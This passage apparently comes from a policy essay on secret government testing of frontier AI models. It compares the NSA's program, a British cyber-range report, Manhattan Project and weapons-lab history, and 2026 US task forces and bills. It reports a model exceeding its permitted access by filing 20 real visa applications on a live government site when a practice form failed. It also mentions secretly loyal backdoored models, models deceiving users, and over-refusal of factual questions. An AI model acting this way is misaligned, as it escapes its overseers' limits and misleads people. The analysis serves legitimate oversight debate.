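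The NSA also has an interest in setting a low threshold for covered models, because the government may ask to use them for a month before anyone else, and a low threshold gives the agency more new tools. According to Defense One, The New York Times reported that the agency was experimenting with Mythos, partly to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Fear of blame also favors a low threshold. If the agency clears a model that criminals then use to shut down a hospital, the public will probably hear of it, but few people will notice a month's unnecessary delay. The voluntary part of the program provides some restraint, because companies could stop cooperating if the NSA designated every model.

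The federation proposes two changes. First, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, but cleared officials would still make the final decision. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't take money from the developers they would assess. Second, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. The federation admits that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable.

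The second change seems clearly worthwhile, because criteria for choosing a hospital or a utility would reveal nothing about how to hack one. The first would help less than it appears. Lincoln Laboratory helped to review TRW's missile defense software and was a partner in the wider program around SKYNET, so it is hardly an outsider. The centers are independent of AI companies, but they get much of their money and all of their secret data from the government. The federation counts their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage.

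Such a center would probably catch a badly built test or a scoring mistake. It would be less likely to tell its sponsor that the threshold was too low or that the NSA had favored one company. The missile defense case suggests that the assessor should choose its own questions, get the raw results rather than a summary, and report to the inspector general and the intelligence committees as well as to the NSA. Congress could also pay for the work directly, so the agency couldn't end it.

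### How Britain published a similar test

The United States already had a civilian body that tested frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which belongs to NIST. In a letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026) on June 26, Ted Budd, a Republican, asked about reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its findings. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with a similar job, still publishes. On December 1 it released *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), an account of how two OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network. Its report answers many of the questions that Warner's remark left open:

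| | Mythos and US classified systems | OpenAI's models and the British test network |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A senator's account of a conversation, and an unnamed official | The testers |
| Target | "Almost all" classified systems, or certain highly sensitive ones | One hardened network with no deliberately planted way in |
| Result | Broke in, or found flaws | Compromised the network in every completed run |
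| Conditions | Not public | No human help, safeguards off, no active defenders |
| Known errors | Not public | A setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start |
| Comparison | "Weeks", with no details | An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded |
| Cost | Not public | A median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra |

The setup mistake is the most useful entry. It made the attack easier, so readers should discount the result somewhat, and they can do so only because the institute admitted it. The NSA may have made similar mistakes in its tests. Readers can also see that a real company with a security team watching its network would be a harder target. The institute still concluded that the result supported OpenAI's decision to put both models in its highest category of cyber risk.

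The comparison is a little unfair to the NSA. The British institute built its network for testing, so it could describe the network without endangering anyone. The NSA can't safely describe the systems that carry American secrets. But it could also build a simulated network and publish results from that, while keeping its tests on real systems classified. It could then compare the two sets of results. If a model did well on one test and badly on the other, that would suggest a fault in one of them.

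Although the institute publishes, it still depends on companies to provide models with their safeguards off, which may make it reluctant to offend them. American secrecy could also affect that access. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, British testers may be unable to warn anyone about a model until it is on sale.

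## Proposals for a secret national AI project and the atomic bomb precedent

Executive Order 14409 keeps the NSA's tests secret but leaves private companies to build the models. Some proposals would put development under government control too, probably in secret. Their supporters often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, usually because they admire its speed. The project also had to test a very dangerous technology in secret, and historians know a good deal about how it did so.

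### The case for a government project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) its top recommendation of the year. AGI means AI at least as good as people at every mental task. The commission wanted the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary to give those companies priority access to scarce supplies. The recommendation did not cover who would test the resulting AI.

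In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred top researchers moving to a secure site. "No startup can handle superintelligence," he wrote. He thought companies could not protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and that decisions about such powerful systems belonged in a government chain of command. He also argued that a secure lead over China would give the United States time to make its systems safe.

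These proposals mix nationalized development, in which the state owns the project or runs it directly, with securitized development, in which private firms do the work under security rules and reviews set by the state. The commission's plan is closer to securitized development. Aschenbrenner's could become either, since he compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The Manhattan Project also combined the two. The Army owned the plants, but companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide operated them, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

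The number of projects may matter more for testing than who owns them. If several companies work under security rules, one can test another's model, and an engineer who falls out with her boss can work for a competitor. A single project would have neither safeguard, even if a private contractor ran it.

A government project could still improve testing in some ways. With no product to launch, its managers could delay a model without losing customers. Its testers could use classified knowledge of hacking and weapons. Tighter security would also make it safer to study a model's most dangerous abilities in detail, because a thief would be less likely to get the results.

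### The case against one

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argued against an American Manhattan Project for AI. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expected China to notice the project, because it would need enormous data centers, and to see it as a bid for permanent dominance. China could then spy on the project, corrupt its training runs through cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb the data centers. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

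If a training run goes wrong in a country that fears sabotage, its engineers have to work out whether they made a mistake or an enemy interfered. Outside experts could help, but officials would have a new reason to keep them away, because the enemy could also learn from a report on the failure whether its attack had worked.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, compared one project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They found the usual arguments about racing and security inconclusive. Merging the companies would end the race between them but might intensify the race with China. A single project would have fewer sites to secure, but spies would try harder to get in. It seemed clearer to them that a single project would concentrate power, because whoever controlled it would face fewer people able to resist. They concluded that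 centralizing was probably a bad idea.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson and Hadshar wrote with their colleague Lukas Finnveden, describes a danger that is particularly hard to test for. A few insiders could train a model to secretly serve them while appearing to serve everyone, then use it to build successors with the same loyalty. Testers who report to those insiders are unlikely to catch this.

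Neither side had much direct evidence, because the public has no secret national AI project to study. The Manhattan Project is the closest precedent.

### The hazard at Oak Ridge

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the Army, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". He also thought it made people work better, because it kept them from getting distracted by other people's problems.

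At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, tens of thousands of people worked in plants that separated uranium-235, the form needed for a bomb, from ordinary uranium. Most had no idea what they were making. Richard Feynman, who had worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, described the danger of this ignorance in a 1975 lecture, *Los Alamos from Below*. His colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge to look into problems with its measurements and saw workers moving a large tank of uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once the uranium was purified. When they said yes, he asked whether it would explode.

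Senior staff at the plant knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and had decided never to keep that much in one place. But they didn't know that water makes much smaller amounts dangerous. Its hydrogen slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones. By modern estimates, a bare sphere of uranium-235 metal needs about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, but about 0.8 kilograms is enough when dissolved in water under the worst conditions. An engineer who only avoided collecting a bomb's worth of metal could therefore have stored about 60 times the dangerous amount. The radiation could have killed the people beside the tank, though the tank would not have exploded like a bomb.

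Los Alamos physicists calculated safe amounts for the plant, and Feynman went to explain them. The Army did not want him to tell the engineers how neutrons behaved. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had told him to reply that the laboratory could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the engineers knew this. The officer in charge thought for a few minutes and agreed. Once the engineers understood the problem, they redesigned the equipment themselves.

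Feynman was a gifted storyteller recalling events 30 years later, so the dialogue may not be exact, but the physics is right and the hazard was real. In 1958 a uranium solution at one of the Oak Ridge plants drained into a drum and started a chain reaction that irradiated eight workers. This happened even though nuclear engineers knew the danger well by then, so sharing information between compartments does not remove the need for good procedures.

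The wartime case is still a very clear example of how compartmentalization can keep people from knowledge they need. Los Alamos had the knowledge, but the people who needed it didn't know there was anything to ask about. Segrè found the problem during a visit for another purpose, and an organization that relies on such visits will miss some of its hazards.

### Open discussion at Los Alamos

Los Alamos was just as secret from the outside world, but Oppenheimer persuaded a reluctant Groves to let its scientists talk to each other. New arrivals could hear lectures on the whole design of the bomb, and scientific staff could discuss work outside their own groups at a regular colloquium. Edward Condon, the associate director, left after a few weeks in 1943, partly because he found the remaining restrictions intolerable.

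The openness helped when the laboratory got its worst test result. One of its two main designs would fire one piece of plutonium into another down a gun barrel. In 1944 Segrè's group tested plutonium made in a reactor and found that too many of its atoms split spontaneously. This released neutrons that would start the chain reaction too early and make the bomb fizzle. Oppenheimer dropped the plutonium gun that July, after more than a year of work. In August he reorganized the laboratory around implosion, a harder method that squeezes the plutonium with explosives. The scientists then insisted on a full test, which took place in New Mexico on July 16, 1945.

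Los Alamos gave up a favored design despite extreme mission pressure, which counts against the prediction that a secret organization will relax its standards after a bad result. But a fizzle would have been impossible to hide or excuse, so everyone had the same reason to believe Segrè's measurement. Managers of an AI project might face a model that does its job well but occasionally deceives its users. They could deploy it and call it a success, so bad test results would meet more resistance.

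Feynman also supervised young soldiers who ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They solved three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission to tell them about the bomb, and they solved nine problems in the next three months, working nights and inventing better methods. The group was also gaining experience, so the nine-fold increase in speed overstates the effect of telling them. But people who know the purpose of a calculation are better able to notice when an answer makes no sense, which is much of a tester's job.

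Groves could point to serious harm from these discussions. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on implosion and took part in them freely, gave the design to the Soviet Union. Compartments did not stop every spy either. George Koval, a Soviet agent at Oak Ridge, got wide access to the site because he worked in radiation safety. Safety inspectors need the kind of broad access a spy would want, which is one reason security officers resist giving it to evaluators.

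Open discussion also didn't make the laboratory careful. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin died after accidents with the same plutonium core, in August 1945 and May 1946. Both men understood the danger. Slotin was holding the core's cover partly open with a screwdriver, a method his colleagues had watched him use before. It had worked many times, much as the shuttle had repeatedly returned safely with damaged seals.

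### The Szilard petition

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had finished most of their work by 1945 and had time to think about how the government would use the bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the government to start the project, wrote a petition dated July 17, the day after the New Mexico test. He and 69 colleagues asked President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

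Because of secrecy, Szilard and the other signers could send their petition to President Truman only through official channels, and so through people they disagreed with. Szilard gave it to Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago work, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Colonel Kenneth Nichols. Groves got it in late July and held it until August 1, when he sent it to the office of Secretary of War Henry Stimson. Truman was abroad at the Potsdam conference and apparently never saw it. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on August 6. Oppenheimer had meanwhile stopped the petition from circulating at Los Alamos. When Szilard tried to publish it after the war, the Army told him it was secret.

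Even if the petition had arrived within a day, it might not have changed anything, because Truman's closest advisers had already considered and rejected a demonstration. The signers also did not speak for everyone. In July Compton had 150 Chicago scientists polled, and only 2 percent wanted to keep the bomb out of the war entirely. The most popular option, with 46 percent, was a "military demonstration in Japan" before full use of the weapon, but this wording was so loose that a reader could have counted Hiroshima as the demonstration.

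The petition concerned the bomb's use, which no test could have settled. American whistleblower law would still treat it as an unprotected policy dispute. In a secret AI project, policy disputes and safety reports would be harder to separate. A researcher who says a model is too unpredictable to run a weapons system is making a claim about both the model's safety and how it should be used.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. In late 1944, when it was clear that Germany was not close to having one, he asked to go home to Britain. Security officers had a file accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, but he showed that most of it was false. He wrote in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) that he was free to leave but had to keep his reasons from his colleagues. The official story was that he was worried about his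 wife in Poland. Other scientists at Los Alamos, some of whom might have shared his doubts, therefore learned nothing from his departure.

### Rival weapons laboratories

In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Edward Teller, a physicist who had pressed for a hydrogen bomb, thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly and wanted a competitor. The competition also gave each laboratory outside critics who had clearances, equipment and a strong incentive to look for its mistakes.

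A dispute over the X-ray laser in the 1980s tested this arrangement. Livermore hoped to use a nuclear explosion to power lasers that would shoot down Soviet missiles. In December 1983 Teller wrote to President Reagan's science adviser that the work was entering its engineering phase. Roy Woodruff, who oversaw the program, thought this was badly misleading and drafted a correction. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, would not let him send it. In 1985 scientists at Los Alamos pointed out that Livermore's instruments might be reading the laser's brightness too high, because the mirrors used to measure it gave off light of their own. Later tests supported the criticism.

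The rival laboratory caught a technical error, while Livermore's director kept a correction from reaching the White House. Woodruff gave up his post in October 1985 but stayed at the laboratory, in a small office that he and his friends nicknamed Gorky West, after the city where the Soviet Union had confined the physicist Andrei Sakharov. The public learned of the letters only in 1987, and the X-ray laser never became a weapon.

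Congress has since required the rival weapons laboratories to check each other's work. The heads of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, a third laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, must assess the arsenal every year, using red teams that include experts from the other two laboratories. This is probably the best existing model for testing a secret AI project, because the outside experts don't depend on the director whose work they judge and already have the clearances.

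Rivals can share blind spots, however. Suppose each of two laboratories misses 20 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 4 percent. Now suppose that half of each laboratory's misses come from an assumption they have in common. Then those faults, 10 percent of the total, will escape both. Of the other 90 percent, each laboratory misses one in nine, so both miss one in 81, and the combined miss rate is

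0.10 + 0.90 × (1/81) ≈ 0.11.

If two reviewers share a mistaken assumption, the second review catches less than half of the errors the first one missed. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had treated one form of lithium in the fuel as nearly inert. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Two AI teams that learned their methods from the same papers could easily share such an assumption.

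Cleared reviewers from outside the laboratories can help with this. In 2006 the JASON panel reviewed research by Livermore and Los Alamos on whether the plutonium in old warheads was decaying. It found that the plutonium in most warhead types would last at least 100 years, compared with earlier estimates of 45 to 60. The finding weakened the Energy Department's case for new warheads and a new factory, but the department still published a summary.

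The government can revoke a reviewer's clearance. In 1949 Oppenheimer chaired a committee of scientists that advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance after a hearing in which the charges included his opposition to that bomb. Nichols, the officer who had forwarded Szilard's petition, wrote the letter of charges. Other cleared advisers would have seen that opposing a weapons program could be used against them. The government overturned the decision against Oppenheimer in 2022, long after his death.

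### Sixteen years of warnings about warheads

The longest campaign by insiders was about accidents. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps that lead to an explosion. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, concluded in a secret 1969 memo that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe.

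Sandia engineers then studied what a fire or crash does to a warhead's wiring. They found, for instance, that charred circuit boards can conduct electricity along paths nobody designed. They solved this by sealing the firing circuits behind a strong switch that opens only for one complicated signal. They also added parts that fail early in a fire, so the weapon stops working before the strong switch can melt.

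Robert Peurifoy took charge of weapon development at Sandia in 1973 and decided that much of the arsenal needed these devices, according to Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013). Peurifoy pressed Sandia to write to its government sponsor, and in November 1974 it sent a letter urging the sponsor to modify or retire older bombs carried by aircraft. The first bomb with the full system entered service in 1977, but the military kept many of the older ones for years.

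The armed services had reasons for adding safety devices slowly. A device that prevented accidents could also stop a weapon from exploding when it was meant to, and commanders wanted weapons that always worked. Modifying old bombs also took money from new ones, and no American weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion.

That record was less reassuring than it sounded. The Pentagon acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Its safety standard since 1968 had been a chance of no more than one in a million of a nuclear explosion in an accident. If the true chance had been one in 100, ten thousand times too high, the probability of getting through all 32 without an explosion would still have been

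0.99³² ≈ 0.72.

The arsenal could therefore have fallen far short of its standard and most likely still have had the same clean record. Peurifoy's engineers had better evidence because they tested the components by burning and crushing them.

In September 1980 a B-52 carrying nuclear missiles caught fire on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and burned for about three hours while the wind blew the flames away from the weapons. Batzel, the director who had blocked Woodruff's letter, told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that a change of wind could have spread plutonium over the area. The missiles remained on alert until June 1990, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took them off the bombers. By then the directors of the weapons laboratories had testified about the risk, and the *Washington Post* had reported on it weeks earlier.

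The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists with security clearances to examine the whole arsenal. Sidney Drell of Stanford University led the panel. The other members were Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore. They reported in December 1990 that for some warheads the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was greater than experts had believed. Three-dimensional accident simulations on new computers had revealed weaknesses that simpler calculations missed. Only about half the arsenal had the modern electrical safety system, introduced 13 years earlier, and about a quarter had explosives that resist detonating in a crash or fire. The panel also criticized the Navy's newest submarine missile, whose warheads surrounded a rocket motor with fuel that could detonate.

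Peurifoy's side largely won, 16 years after the letter. He could keep arguing because Sandia was a permanent institution that employed him to worry about weapon safety, and because his proof was burned hardware that a skeptic could inspect. Even so, his technical arguments weren't enough until Congress and the press became involved. The end of the Cold War also helped by making it much easier to take missiles off alert. AI models now go out of date within months, so a safety campaign that took even two years would be too late to help them.

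### The Super Intelligence Force and the SAFE AI Act

The federal government has so far preferred a loose form of securitized development. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The four-point plan relies on independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

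On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It answers to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The vice president, the defense secretary and the Treasury secretary are also members. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, wrote that it had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The 120 days began when the task force adopted its charter on October 15, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, so the report would be due on February 12, 2027.

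Officials have also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, including "model control and accountability". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) notes that the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules. One of the task force's aims is to prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

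Putting an intelligence chief in charge makes some sense because Clayton can read what the NSA learns about foreign spying and about the models themselves. But it also gives the job of weighing the risks to people who want to use the technology. Clayton oversees agencies that are adopting AI, and one of his three vice chairs, Emil Michael, is the Pentagon's technology chief, so neither is an independent judge of whether the government should slow down.

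On December 3 the six companies agreed that by the end of the year each would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By January 31 they will have minimum standards for internal controls and aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company will also hire its own auditor, which gives an auditor that wants the next contract a reason to be lenient.

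The government's own testers, who work at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, have a similar problem. The center is apparently the renamed civilian center that Senator Budd asked about in June. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. An evaluator who reports to the White House may find it harder to criticize a company the White House has just praised or to clear one it is fighting in court.

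A draft bill in Congress would create much stronger checks. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. It proposes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said it "brings in an outside set of eyes".

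*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposal to station government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would test models before a company released them or used them internally. Two competing bills would rely on private verification organizations. Testing before internal use is an improvement over the NSA's program, which examines models before their release. Unlike the Manhattan Project's bombs, which had no effect until they were dropped, a new AI model can work on its company's own research long before the company sells it.

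The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations inspectors at every American nuclear plant and moves them after some years so that they don't become too friendly with the staff. It also publishes most of their findings. If the SAFE AI Act's evaluators could send their findings only to officials with clearances, outsiders would have to trust both the companies and the evaluators. Delay may be the more immediate weakness. Hashim and colleagues noted that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, although the emergency powers would apply almost at once.

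### Secrecy inside the companies

AI companies already keep a lot secret, so a national project would not replace an open industry with a closed one. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023, so for about seven months only its staff and invited testers knew what the model could do. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", a form of compartmentalization in which staff could discuss certain projects only with colleagues who had been let in on them. The newspaper also reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some research papers for six months.

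Companies have also kept bad news from outsiders. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of its technology. The *New York Times* reported more than a year later that executives had told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI. Aschenbrenner, then an employee, wrote a memo to the board criticizing the company's security. OpenAI fired him in 2024 and denied that the memo was the reason.

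Anthropic's visa incident went better. During tests in May and August 2026, one of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Anthropic itself reported this to the government and told the public in October. The task force responded that companies must disclose incidents immediately, and Michael is designing a system for reporting them to federal officials.

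Such reports would reach officials sooner, but the public might hear less, since a company might comply with the rules by telling only the government. Other developers learned from Anthropic's account that a model may look for a live website when a practice one breaks, and they could check their own tests for the same problem. Compartmentalization kept that kind of knowledge from staff at Oak Ridge.

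The important difference between company secrets and state secrets is the consequences of revealing them. OpenAI once required departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on its governance team, refused to sign in 2024, although he believed the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox published the terms that May, OpenAI dropped them within days and released former staff from the agreements. A federal law also lets employees disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. By contrast, an employee who gives classified test results to a reporter can go to prison, and the agency will not waive the rule because it is embarrassed.

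Companies can also check each other, as the weapons laboratories do. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. OpenAI's testers found, among other faults, that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure. Anthropic's testers found that some OpenAI models were too willing to help with harmful requests. The exchange was voluntary and covered only released models. Merging the companies would end such exchanges unless the government kept two competing teams, as it did with Los Alamos and Livermore.

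### Would the 2026 resignations have been possible?

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. He thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, then put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, but judged current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

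If both companies had been working under classification, Coxon could still have resigned, and he could probably still have warned of extinction, because a general opinion contains no secrets. But people with access to the most sensitive programs usually have to submit what they write about their work for government review, often for life. A reviewer would have removed any test result that supported the warning. Reporters could not have checked the warning with his colleagues without asking them to risk prosecution. Officials could have replied, perhaps correctly, that he had seen only one compartment and didn't know about the safeguards in another.

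Secrecy would weaken Robinson's complaint more. His complaint matters because he knew how OpenAI's safety reports were written, but in a classified project those reports would be secret, so the public could not compare his criticism with them. A statement like Hubinger's might never be published, because an employee who wants to keep a clearance has little reason to publish a personal estimate that his project could kill everyone.

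| Check | In autumn 2026 | With several companies under security rules | In one national project |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher quits and says why | Limited mainly by contract | General opinions only, after review | The same, with no competing employer to join |
| A current employee publishes a risk estimate | Possible if the employer tolerates it | Needs government approval | Needs government approval |
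| A competitor tests the model | Voluntary, after release | Possible for cleared staff | Impossible without a second team |
| An inspector general investigates | No general power over companies | Covers the government's role and contracts | Full access in principle |
| Congress's intelligence committees ask questions | Companies can be slow to answer | Can demand secret briefings | Can demand secret briefings and cut the budget |

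Classification would strengthen some checks. An inspector general cannot read OpenAI's test results today, but could read those of a government laboratory. Congress could cut off the project's funding. It once had a committee on atomic energy with a legal right to know everything the nuclear program was doing, although its members were mostly enthusiasts for the program. These checks work only if somebody tells the overseers where to look, which a public resignation can do.

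The public record doesn't show how much the resignations achieved. The companies signed their commitment and Trump created his task force within weeks of them, but other alarming incidents that summer may also have contributed. Quitting also doesn't prove that someone is right. Coxon and Hubinger worked for the same company and reached different conclusions about whether to stay. Outsiders could at least hear both of them, whereas Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos thought he had gone home because of his wife.
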